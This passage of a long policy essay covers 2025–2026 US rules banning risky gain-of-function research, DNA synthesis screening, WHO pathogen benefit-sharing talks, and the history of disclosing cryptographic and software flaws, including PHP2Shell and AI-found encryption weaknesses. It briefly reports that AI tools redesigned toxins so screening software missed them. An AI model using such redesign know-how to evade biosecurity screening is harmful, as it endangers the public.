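COVID-19 exposed a flaw in the definition, because the disease killed a small share of those who caught it yet caused a global catastrophe. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the advisory board's draft reforms would have extended reviews beyond very lethal pathogens. In May 2024, the White House adopted a new policy that expanded the reviews, though by less than an earlier proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that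 he gave the policy an A minus for clarity but regretted that the public would learn so little about the risky projects.

American laboratories had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Donald Trump ordered officials to replace it and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. His order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

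### The ban of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which officials released on 28 July, prohibits federal funding for work on a germ or toxin that aims at, or runs a substantial risk of, any of these outcomes:

- making it more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life
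- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it hardier or helping it spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating one that is extinct or eradicated.

The ban applies only if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines to include an information hazard.

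The American policy of 2012 listed nearly the same seven outcomes, but they triggered only a closer review, and only for research on 15 listed germs and toxins. They now trigger a ban, and the list is gone. The new definition covers any microbe that can cause disease in a living thing or spoil food or equipment. Microbiologists often make bacteria resistant to a drug to learn how resistance arises, so whether that work is banned depends largely on how officials interpret "significant". Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, which is odd in a flat prohibition.

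Federal agencies appoint a single board to review research that might produce one of the forbidden outcomes. The applicants and a committee at their institution must first assess the risks and show how they will avoid that outcome. The board then has 90 days to advise the funding agency, or 30 in urgent cases. It must name its members and publish a yearly account of its recommendations, with sensitive details removed. This process is more open than the 2017 system, though the agencies still make the final decision.

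Most projects will never reach the board, because researchers themselves certify that their work raises no concern. The board may audit up to 25% of these statements each year, so a false one has at most a one in four chance of being checked at random. If an experiment unexpectedly does raise concern, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This rule would have suited the mousepox case well.

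Violators can lose their current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. That law lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, which gives a technician who sees a false statement a reason to report it.

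NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Lipsitch had wanted stricter controls for over a decade, but he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the "error bars" for how agencies might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the government intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious diseases.

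Lipsitch's criticism follows from the policy's wording. Gronvall's is harder to judge because it concerns motives, and the official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the policy is not intended to impede basic research or its publication. But the policy could discourage harmless work even if nobody intended that. Scientists can be punished for failing to recognise a dangerous result, and a university that might lose years of funding has good reason to turn down a borderline project. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

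The suspensions of 2025 suggest how broadly such rules can apply. According to a Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects remain suspended until agencies have issued their guidance and the review board is working. The policy gave agencies until mid-October to set up the board. It set a deadline for the guidance of 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, or mid-November and mid-January 2027 respectively. Universities must have their own review committees by January.

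### Beyond the reach of federal money

The 2026 policy works by withholding grants, and its drafters acknowledge that only new legislation could stop all dangerous pathogen research in the United States. A company that takes no federal money can continue this research. The government "strongly" encourages it to adopt similar procedures and warns that refusing may count against it if it applies for a grant.

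In 2022 scientists at Boston University made a hybrid coronavirus that killed most of the infected mice. The university argued that the federal rules did not apply because the government had not funded the study. Under the new policy, a university with some federal funding must screen all its life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and report any dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal funder each year. The funder still could not forbid an experiment it had not funded, but it would learn of the work and might be less willing to give the university another grant.

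Computer modelling is mostly exempt from the ban. If no foreign "entity of concern" is involved, a scientist may use federal money to design a new pathogen on a computer, and the ban applies only when someone proposes to make it.

The United States can influence research abroad only where it funds it. The policy forbids grants for research in "countries of concern" and requires laboratories elsewhere to meet American safety standards. Supporters can point to Wuhan, where the US government paid for part of the coronavirus research but could not get the laboratory's notebooks when it asked for them. However, withdrawing funding does not stop the work, and the funder loses what little right it had to ask questions. Fouchier's laboratory is in the Netherlands and Kawaoka also has one in Tokyo, so even the best-known experiments could continue under other governments' rules.

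Insiders are a different problem because they already have permission. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a security clearance, legitimate access and a long record of useful work, and reviewing his grant proposals would have revealed nothing. Separate federal rules now require background checks and registration for people who handle the most dangerous germs, and the 2026 policy leaves those rules in place. Colleagues who notice missing samples or strange behaviour are probably a better safeguard, if they have somewhere to report what they see.

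Accident reports help with ordinary carelessness. NIH's guidelines from the 1970s cover only research with engineered DNA, so an accident with a natural virus can fall outside them. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy for all biological hazards (NIH, 2026). Laboratories would have to report every incident at the two highest safety levels, including possible exposures, as well as any release that might endanger the neighbourhood, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026).

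### Checking orders for DNA

Anyone who wants to turn a published genome into a virus needs the DNA, and most laboratories buy it from specialised companies. Governments can therefore use screening of DNA orders to check people whom grant rules don't cover. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea of screening to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. Within a few years, companies were voluntarily comparing orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checking who their customers were.

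Voluntary screening puts companies that screen at a disadvantage, because rivals that don't can deliver faster and more cheaply. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and American DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to require screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA and RNA that covers only recipients of federal life sciences funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these recipients will have to buy from approved suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of the genetic code), keep records for eight years, verify their customers and report suspicious orders to federal authorities. The National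 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, will test the screening systems instead of relying on companies' own claims. Benchtop machines that print DNA must refuse any job that an approved system has not authorised. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

Private buyers can still avoid screening, because a supplier that serves only private buyers does not have to screen anything. Two bills in Congress would close that gap. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, drew on an article in *Science* to report that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy but warned that someone might evade it by dividing an order among several companies. To catch this, suppliers or the authorities would have to compare orders, which would mean sharing customer information that companies normally keep private. Gronvall pointed out that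 the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without synthesising DNA from scratch. NIST has to do the work with no guarantee of extra money.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to influence other countries through trade, since foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to meet them. This could spread screening faster than a treaty would, at least among those suppliers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own rules.

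Researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. They told suppliers and software makers privately, helped them improve the software, and published in 2025. The improved software still missed a few per cent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. A separate organisation holds the sensitive data and decides which researchers may see it. Nobody could set up a similar arrangement in time for the H5N1 papers.

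### The genome that everybody needed

Openness was the right policy for another genome, that of the virus behind the new pneumonia in Wuhan. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced it by 5 January 2020. Chinese authorities had told laboratories not to publish without permission, but on 11 January Zhang let Edward Holmes, a colleague in Australia, post the genome on a public website. German scientists had a diagnostic test ready within days, and researchers at NIH and the American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design by 13 January, all without needing a sample of the virus. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March.

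The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after he published. Several Chinese government laboratories had also sequenced the virus by early January and kept the result from the public for a week or more. Another Chinese scientist had submitted a nearly identical sequence to an American database on 28 December, but its operators returned it with technical questions and never published it. Publishing it then would have released the sequence two weeks earlier, a long time at the start of an epidemic, although nobody can say how many lives that would have saved.

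The same genome let a Swiss laboratory rebuild the virus from synthetic DNA within weeks. The virus was already spreading, so an attacker gained almost nothing from the genome, while every hospital and vaccine maker needed it immediately. Publishing it was therefore less alarming than Joy and Kurzweil's reasoning would suggest. The balance was reversed for the 1918 virus, which no longer circulated, because its genome offered something that nobody could collect from a patient. The altered H5N1 strains were closer to the 1918 case, though defenders of the research expected similar strains to emerge naturally before long.

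### Who gets the vaccine

Countries that share pathogen samples do not always benefit from what others make with them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to the WHO because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a scheme under which manufacturers that use shared influenza viruses promise vaccines or other help in return.

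The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, is supposed to extend that bargain to other pathogens with pandemic potential. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO up to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests, and donate at least half of that share. Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which they must adopt before countries can sign the agreement.

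The WHO's members missed their first deadline for agreeing on the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex, and on 22 May 2026 they extended the talks by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two proposals before them in July, one from African countries and one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories under the WHO, recognised databases for genetic sequences and binding contracts with users. They differ over where samples and data should be held, who may pass them on and under what conditions, and when a company starts to owe something in return. More than 80 countries want standard contracts, while some governments would accept minimum terms and let the WHO negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

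A strict system would record who downloads each sequence, so that a company could not use one and then deny it. But the SARS-CoV-2 genome helped so many people so quickly in January 2020 because anyone could copy it without signing anything. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that tying vaccines to access gives poorer countries little leverage, since companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. He would impose the obligation when a manufacturer asks governments for permission to sell its product. Governments could then enforce it without proving whose sequence the company had used, and scientists could keep sharing freely. His plan depends on whether the countries with the largest markets are willing to impose that condition, and one of them, the United States, left the WHO in January 2026.

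Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that the September round ended without consensus even on how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. After two more weeks of talks in November, members reaffirmed that they would finish the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

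## 1976 to 2026: publishing cryptography and software flaws

Cryptography, where researchers routinely publish attacks on one another's work, offers the strongest case for openness about dangerous knowledge. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key should have to stay secret, because users can change it in a moment, while replacing a cipher takes years.

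Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are secure. A proof would have to rule out every attack anyone might think of. A designer who fails to break their own cipher learns little, because someone cleverer may succeed. The best evidence that a cipher is secure is that many capable people with something to gain from breaking it have attacked it in public and failed.

In 1997 NIST invited anyone to propose a new American standard cipher. Fifteen designs qualified, and the competing teams then tried to break one another's designs. Cryptographers found a weakness in one candidate, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. The winning design, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which still protects much of the world's data. In 2022 two researchers in Leuven took about an hour on a single processor core to break SIKE, which NIST was considering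 as a defence against future quantum computers. Hardly anyone depended on SIKE yet, so the failure did little damage.

Secret ciphers don't go through this test. Police and emergency services in many countries use a radio standard called TETRA, whose ciphers the industry kept confidential from the 1990s. In 2023 Dutch researchers reported that one of these ciphers was so weak that an ordinary computer could break it in about a minute. A spy who had found the weakness earlier would have had no reason to disclose it.

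But openness only allows people to look for flaws, and often nobody does. Heartbleed, a flaw in the freely readable code that secured a large share of websites, went unnoticed for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Flaws that people do find sometimes go unfixed for years. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that a random number generator in an American standard could contain a back door. NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had put a back door in it.

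### The NSA and the academics

Until the 1970s governments did nearly all serious cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a practical system based on Diffie and Hellman's ideas. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not read.

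In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society of engineers that its members might break arms export law by discussing cryptography at international meetings. The agency said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers took the risk seriously enough that Hellman presented two students' papers himself that October. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other from private inventors who had built a voice scrambler. Under the orders, the applicants could have gone to prison for discussing their own inventions. After protests, the government lifted both orders within months.

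Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried negotiation. The agency would have preferred a compulsory system, but in 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary one. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, the agency could request changes, and an advisory committee would hear disputes. Authors could still publish regardless of the outcome. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented because he thought any such restraint was unnecessary and likely to discourage research.

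Some authors took part, and the agency seldom objected. But in 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle describing two new ciphers. A reviewer passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. A committee like the physicists' of 1940 would have struggled to prevent publication, because by the 1980s cryptographers worked in several countries and companies wanted to sell what they invented.

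### A secret that lasted sixteen years

The best counterexample to this openness comes from the previous American standard cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977. IBM designed it with advice from the NSA. Neither would explain some of the design choices, so outsiders suspected a deliberate weakness.

In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by studying how small changes in a message alter the encrypted result. It worked very well against several ciphers, including one that a Japanese telephone company had published in 1987, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES at IBM, explained that IBM and the NSA had known the method by 1974 and that the designers had strengthened DES against it. They said nothing because an explanation would have revealed the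 method, and the United States would have lost its lead over other countries.

American users probably benefited from this secrecy. But only two organisations held the secret, both could discipline their staff, and they had protected their own cipher before anyone else knew it needed protecting. Designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers that the NSA could presumably attack.

The closed group, however, apparently did not prepare DES for linear cryptanalysis, another general method of attack, which Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published in 1993. The public critics had been wrong about the unexplained choices but right that the key was too short. Diffie and Hellman wrote in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

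Other secrets did not last as long. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had invented the essentials of both the Stanford and the MIT systems by 1974. They told nobody outside the intelligence services, but academics reinvented both within four years.

### Weak encryption for export

American law treated strong encryption as a munition. In the early 1990s, companies could easily get export permission only for software with keys of 40 bits or less. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used spare computers to break a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, faced a three-year criminal investigation after his encryption program PGP spread abroad. MIT Press meanwhile printed the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan.

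A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Most of its members had received secret briefings, but they found that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the secret information. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code written by Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, was protected speech, though the court later agreed to rehear the case. By then foreign companies were already selling strong encryption. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of most commercial encryption after a single technical review and lifted most export restrictions on published source code.

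Police and intelligence agencies did lose access to some communications, because criminals now use encryption that investigators often cannot read. The old export restrictions also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the deliberately weak ciphers once required for exported software, and that attackers could exploit this against people with modern browsers.

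### Silence, publication or a deadline

A flaw in software that millions of people already use is harder to publish safely than a flaw in a proposed cipher. In the early 1990s many companies responded slowly to private reports, because fixes cost money and customers suffered most of the damage. Frustrated researchers began publishing full details immediately, many of them on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. This warned users and embarrassed companies into fixing the flaws, but it also left users exposed until a fix was available. Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy" in 2001.

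Most of the industry settled on coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker and the public is told after a fixed period for repair. The maker reproduces the flaw, writes a fix and checks that it breaks nothing else. The finder and the maker agree on a release date, and other companies that distribute the software prepare their own fixed versions under an embargo. On that date, the maker releases the fix and the warning together and credits the finder. If the maker misses the deadline, the finder publishes the flaw anyway.

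The disclosure deadline gives the software's maker a reason to fix a flaw quickly, even without a legal requirement. CERT/CC, an American coordination centre, adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has used 90 days since 2014. The finder's incentives to report a flaw to the maker are less reliable. Many companies pay for reports, but brokers who supply governments have offered over $2 million for a single method of breaking into a phone, on condition that the seller keeps it secret.

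Disclosure seems to speed up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure raised the chance of a repair at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. In Project Zero's first five years, about 96% of the flaws it reported were fixed within the deadline, including a short grace period. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, though companies were also improving for other reasons.

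Users then have to install the repair. Moody's, the credit rating company, found in October 2026 that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch.

### How soon someone else finds it

A long private period is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw meanwhile. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of them in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, put the yearly rate at 15% to 20% for a larger set, mostly flaws in browsers and phones. If *r* is the yearly rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 90 days is about

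1 − (1 − *r*)^(1/4),

which is 1.5% for the RAND figure and about 5% for a rate of 20%. A company can reasonably take that risk for a proper repair. Over five years the same rates give 25% and 67%.

Low rediscovery rates also support an argument for leaving flaws alone. In 2005, Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding security holes was a good idea, since he could not show that years of searching had noticeably reduced the number that remained. If criminals would probably never have found a flaw, announcing it may do net harm, because many users will not install the patch.

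Spy agencies have a similar reason to keep software flaws for their own use, but the tools they build to exploit those flaws can be stolen. The NSA reportedly exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Microsoft repaired it in March 2017, apparently after a warning from the agency. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's stolen tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, criminals or spies used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and hit computers in about 150 countries. Most victims had not installed Microsoft's March repair.

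### PHP, October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. Its code is public, and a small group of volunteers and contractors handles reports of flaws (Daubois 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). On 21 October 2026, the PHP project fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a server.

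A developer had noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so the work stalled for months. The Foundation called this "a structural failure". No outside finder was involved, and the team had no deadline.

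That changed on 11 August 2026, when Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under a programme run by OpenAI, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and another firm, Wiz, added a further line of attack within two weeks. Older estimates of rediscovery would make such a coincidence very unlikely, but the finders were examining the same program in the same month, and at least two had access to similar AI tools. Attackers with comparable tools might well look in the same places, which is a reason for shorter deadlines. Repairs have not sped up to match, because a person still works on every patch. Between July and October the team also had to handle more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

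The team planned to release the repairs on 22 October, 72 days after the reports. On the afternoon of 20 October, a forum user posted the flaws' reference numbers. European and British authorities then told organisations to prepare to patch immediately (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The leak contained no technical details, but according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack that evening, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The team brought the release forward by only a day because distributors were still packaging the repairs, and an immediate release would have left many users with no easy way to install them.

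The forum user later claimed not to have known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. If so, the user never weighed the harm, and this was not a case of the unilateralist's curse. An embargo that covers many companies can fail because the news reaches someone who does not know the embargo exists.

Others may already have known about the flaws. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the repairs, and so three days before the forum post. Someone had either learned of them another way or found them independently. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the repairs came out and that many servers ran outdated versions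 of PHP.

Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, describes many websites shutting down as a precaution. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of a disaster does not show that it had, because the shutdowns and hurried patching may have prevented one. Ten weeks of private work had produced a fix by the time the news broke.

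Another flaw in PHP became public two days after the October release, before a repair was available. The project was still preparing the repair on 19 November, nearly four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That day it fixed seven critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete October repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). A longer private period might have given the developers time to notice that the October repair was incomplete.

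### The cryptographic findings of 2026

AI companies at first followed the cryptographers' custom. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a greatly improved attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that anyone can check the HAWK result by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is subtler, because even if a computer verifies a proof of it, experts still have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

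On 30 November Anthropic published findings about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new "post-quantum" standards. The findings suggest that two of the new algorithms have weaker foundations than cryptographers had expected, but the attack would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are separate and affect encryption in use today, so the companies withheld the methods. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, had said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in a notice of its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

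Neither the companies nor the government said which standards were affected, or whether the findings broke them or only weakened the assumptions behind them. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the resulting speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Naming the algorithms would have reassured everyone who used different ones and helped the rest decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown rival laboratories where to look.

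VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had been talking to the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. They had not defeated it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them complied. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of this, but compares it to a secret regulatory regime.

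The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosure but not slowing the research. Cryptography is strong because people have attacked it openly for decades, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the two AI companies' separate discoveries support the argument.

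The case for a pause is stronger than this reply suggests. If the next step takes enormous computing power, rivals with less of it may need much longer to take it, unless they can steal the result. The NSA already knew enough to urge everyone to change their encryption, so defenders might have learned little more from a finished attack. A pause would still have been risky if other laboratories carried on, because the government would then have known less about how much time remained. A pause can make sense only if people use the time to replace the old encryption.

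### How quickly a defence can arrive

Publication is safest when a defence can reach everyone quickly, so the disclosure calculation favours publishing flaws that can be patched. A website that installs a PHP update in time is safe from the flaw it fixes. Replacing encryption takes years, because organisations must first find every place they use it, and some of it is built into equipment. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years and now hope to finish in the first half of 2027, but few hospitals or water companies could move that fast.

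Replacement also comes too late for messages that someone has already recorded. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem in a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until attackers can break it. Some data will be exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for six years, replacing its encryption takes three years, and attackers need eight years to break the old encryption. Six plus three is more than eight, so records sent late in the third year will become readable while they are still sensitive. If a warning gets the hospital to finish the replacement in two years, this no longer happens. But publishing the attack method might let attackers succeed in four years, which would expose every record sent under the old encryption while it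 is still sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI are in effect trying to shorten the replacement time, *y*, without shortening the time attackers need, *z*.

Courts have faced a similar choice over physical products. In 2008 a Dutch court let researchers publish flaws in a chip card used for public transport and door locks, despite its manufacturer's objections. In 2013, after Volkswagen sued, an English court stopped a team that included some of the same researchers from publishing a weakness in anti-theft chips in cars. The paper appeared two years later with one sentence removed. Fixing the weakness meant replacing hardware, so publication in 2013 would have helped thieves long before it helped most drivers.

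There may be no defence against a dangerous pathogen. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists designed quickly, took more than a year to reach most people. A developer also cannot recall an AI model once people have downloaded its weights. A 90-day deadline works on a software company because the company can usually finish a repair in that time. If nobody can produce a defence before the deadline, it only helps attackers, who know when to expect the details.

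## 1989 to 2008: openness, renunciation or regulation of AI

When Admiral Inman asked academic cryptographers for restraint, he in effect admitted that a few outsiders might discover things that foreign governments' secret agencies had missed. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College and former head of a research laboratory, drew the unintended conclusion that if a few mathematicians working in public could outdo other countries' secret agencies, they could probably outdo the NSA as well. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) argued more generally that openness strengthens a democracy more than it strengthens its enemies. The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), published the essay. After Kantrowitz died in 2008, Peterson wrote in *Arthur Kantrowitz, 1913-2008, Foresight Advisor* that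 the essay still guided the institute's work.

### Why secrecy might pay only at first

Kantrowitz took his title from Niels Bohr, who had said that secrecy was a dictatorship's best weapon and that openness should be a democracy's. Kantrowitz used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions, which is much less than full transparency. He had no objection to keeping submarines' positions secret, and he accepted that secrecy often works in wartime. He was writing about weapons research during a long peacetime rivalry.

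Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people defend for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error at a conference or in a journal, but in a secret project the critic has to win a political fight against superiors. Secrecy also hinders new ideas, because inventors usually need to persuade outsiders before their own hierarchy will listen. It may do little harm to a project that makes small, planned improvements, but a project that attempts a large advance will have to discard some of its early ideas, and secrecy makes that harder.

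Secrecy also protects people who abuse it. A 1982 order by President Reagan barred officials from classifying information to hide crimes or inefficiency, or to avoid embarrassment. Kantrowitz read the order as a list of what officials used secrecy for. He thought such habits spread gradually, as people saw their colleagues benefit and go unpunished. A new organisation could therefore do well in secret for a few years, while its staff still behaved as they had in open science. This would explain why the wartime laboratories succeeded, but it would not make them a model for peacetime.

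As a remedy, Kantrowitz wanted the government to pay for open research alongside its secret programmes, with no contact between the two. His main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. It would fail if an attacker could send decoys that the defence could not tell from real warheads. Kantrowitz wanted to keep the designs of American decoys secret but let independent scientists study the general problem in public, so that voters could judge whether the defence was likely to work.

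The essay contains few examples and no measurements. Kantrowitz observed that technology had advanced fastest in the open societies of western Europe and America, but those societies differed from others in many ways besides openness. He admitted that researchers, including himself, are biased in favour of publication.

His claim that secret organisations decay over time is the easiest to check against the historical record, which gives it little support. The NSA had worked in secret for more than twenty years by 1974, when it and IBM understood differential cryptanalysis, long before academics published it. Nor is there any obvious sign that the agency or the big weapons contractors did worse work in the 1980s than in the 1950s. Kantrowitz could have replied that a secret agency's failures are secret too, and DES was apparently not designed to resist linear cryptanalysis. Many private companies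 also count against his claim, since they develop products in secret and prosper, but their projects tend to be shorter and customers eventually see the results. Kantrowitz was probably right that secrecy deprives a project of useful criticism, but he did not show that this harm keeps growing until it outweighs the benefit.

### Equal access and unequal power

The novelist and physicist David Brin wanted openness to apply to everyone. In his late-1990s book *The Transparent Society*, he expected cameras and databases to spread regardless of the law, and wanted citizens to be able to watch the officials and companies that watched them. In a passage that Brin (2013) quotes in *Deep insights on info age problems*, the security specialist Dan Geer later summarised the idea: if you lose control over the data that others collect about you, freedom survives only if everyone else loses control too.

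Bruce Schneier, also a security specialist, replied in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that equal access to information does not give people equal power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases for your name and put you on a watch list. You can ask to see the officer's card, but you can do little with it. Schneier compared existing power to an exponent applied to the value of new information. If a citizen's exponent is 1 and a government's is 2, ten facts are worth 10 to the citizen and 100 to the government. With twenty facts each, the values are 20 and 400. Both have gained, but the gap has grown from 90 to 380.

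Schneier therefore favoured openness for the powerful and privacy for everyone else. He described a 17-year-old who secretly recorded his interrogation on a music player. Schneier called him a murder suspect, but the charge in fact concerned a shooting in a New York lift.

The detective had denied under oath that he questioned the suspect. After the recording came out, the prosecution offered a sentence of seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective was charged with perjury.

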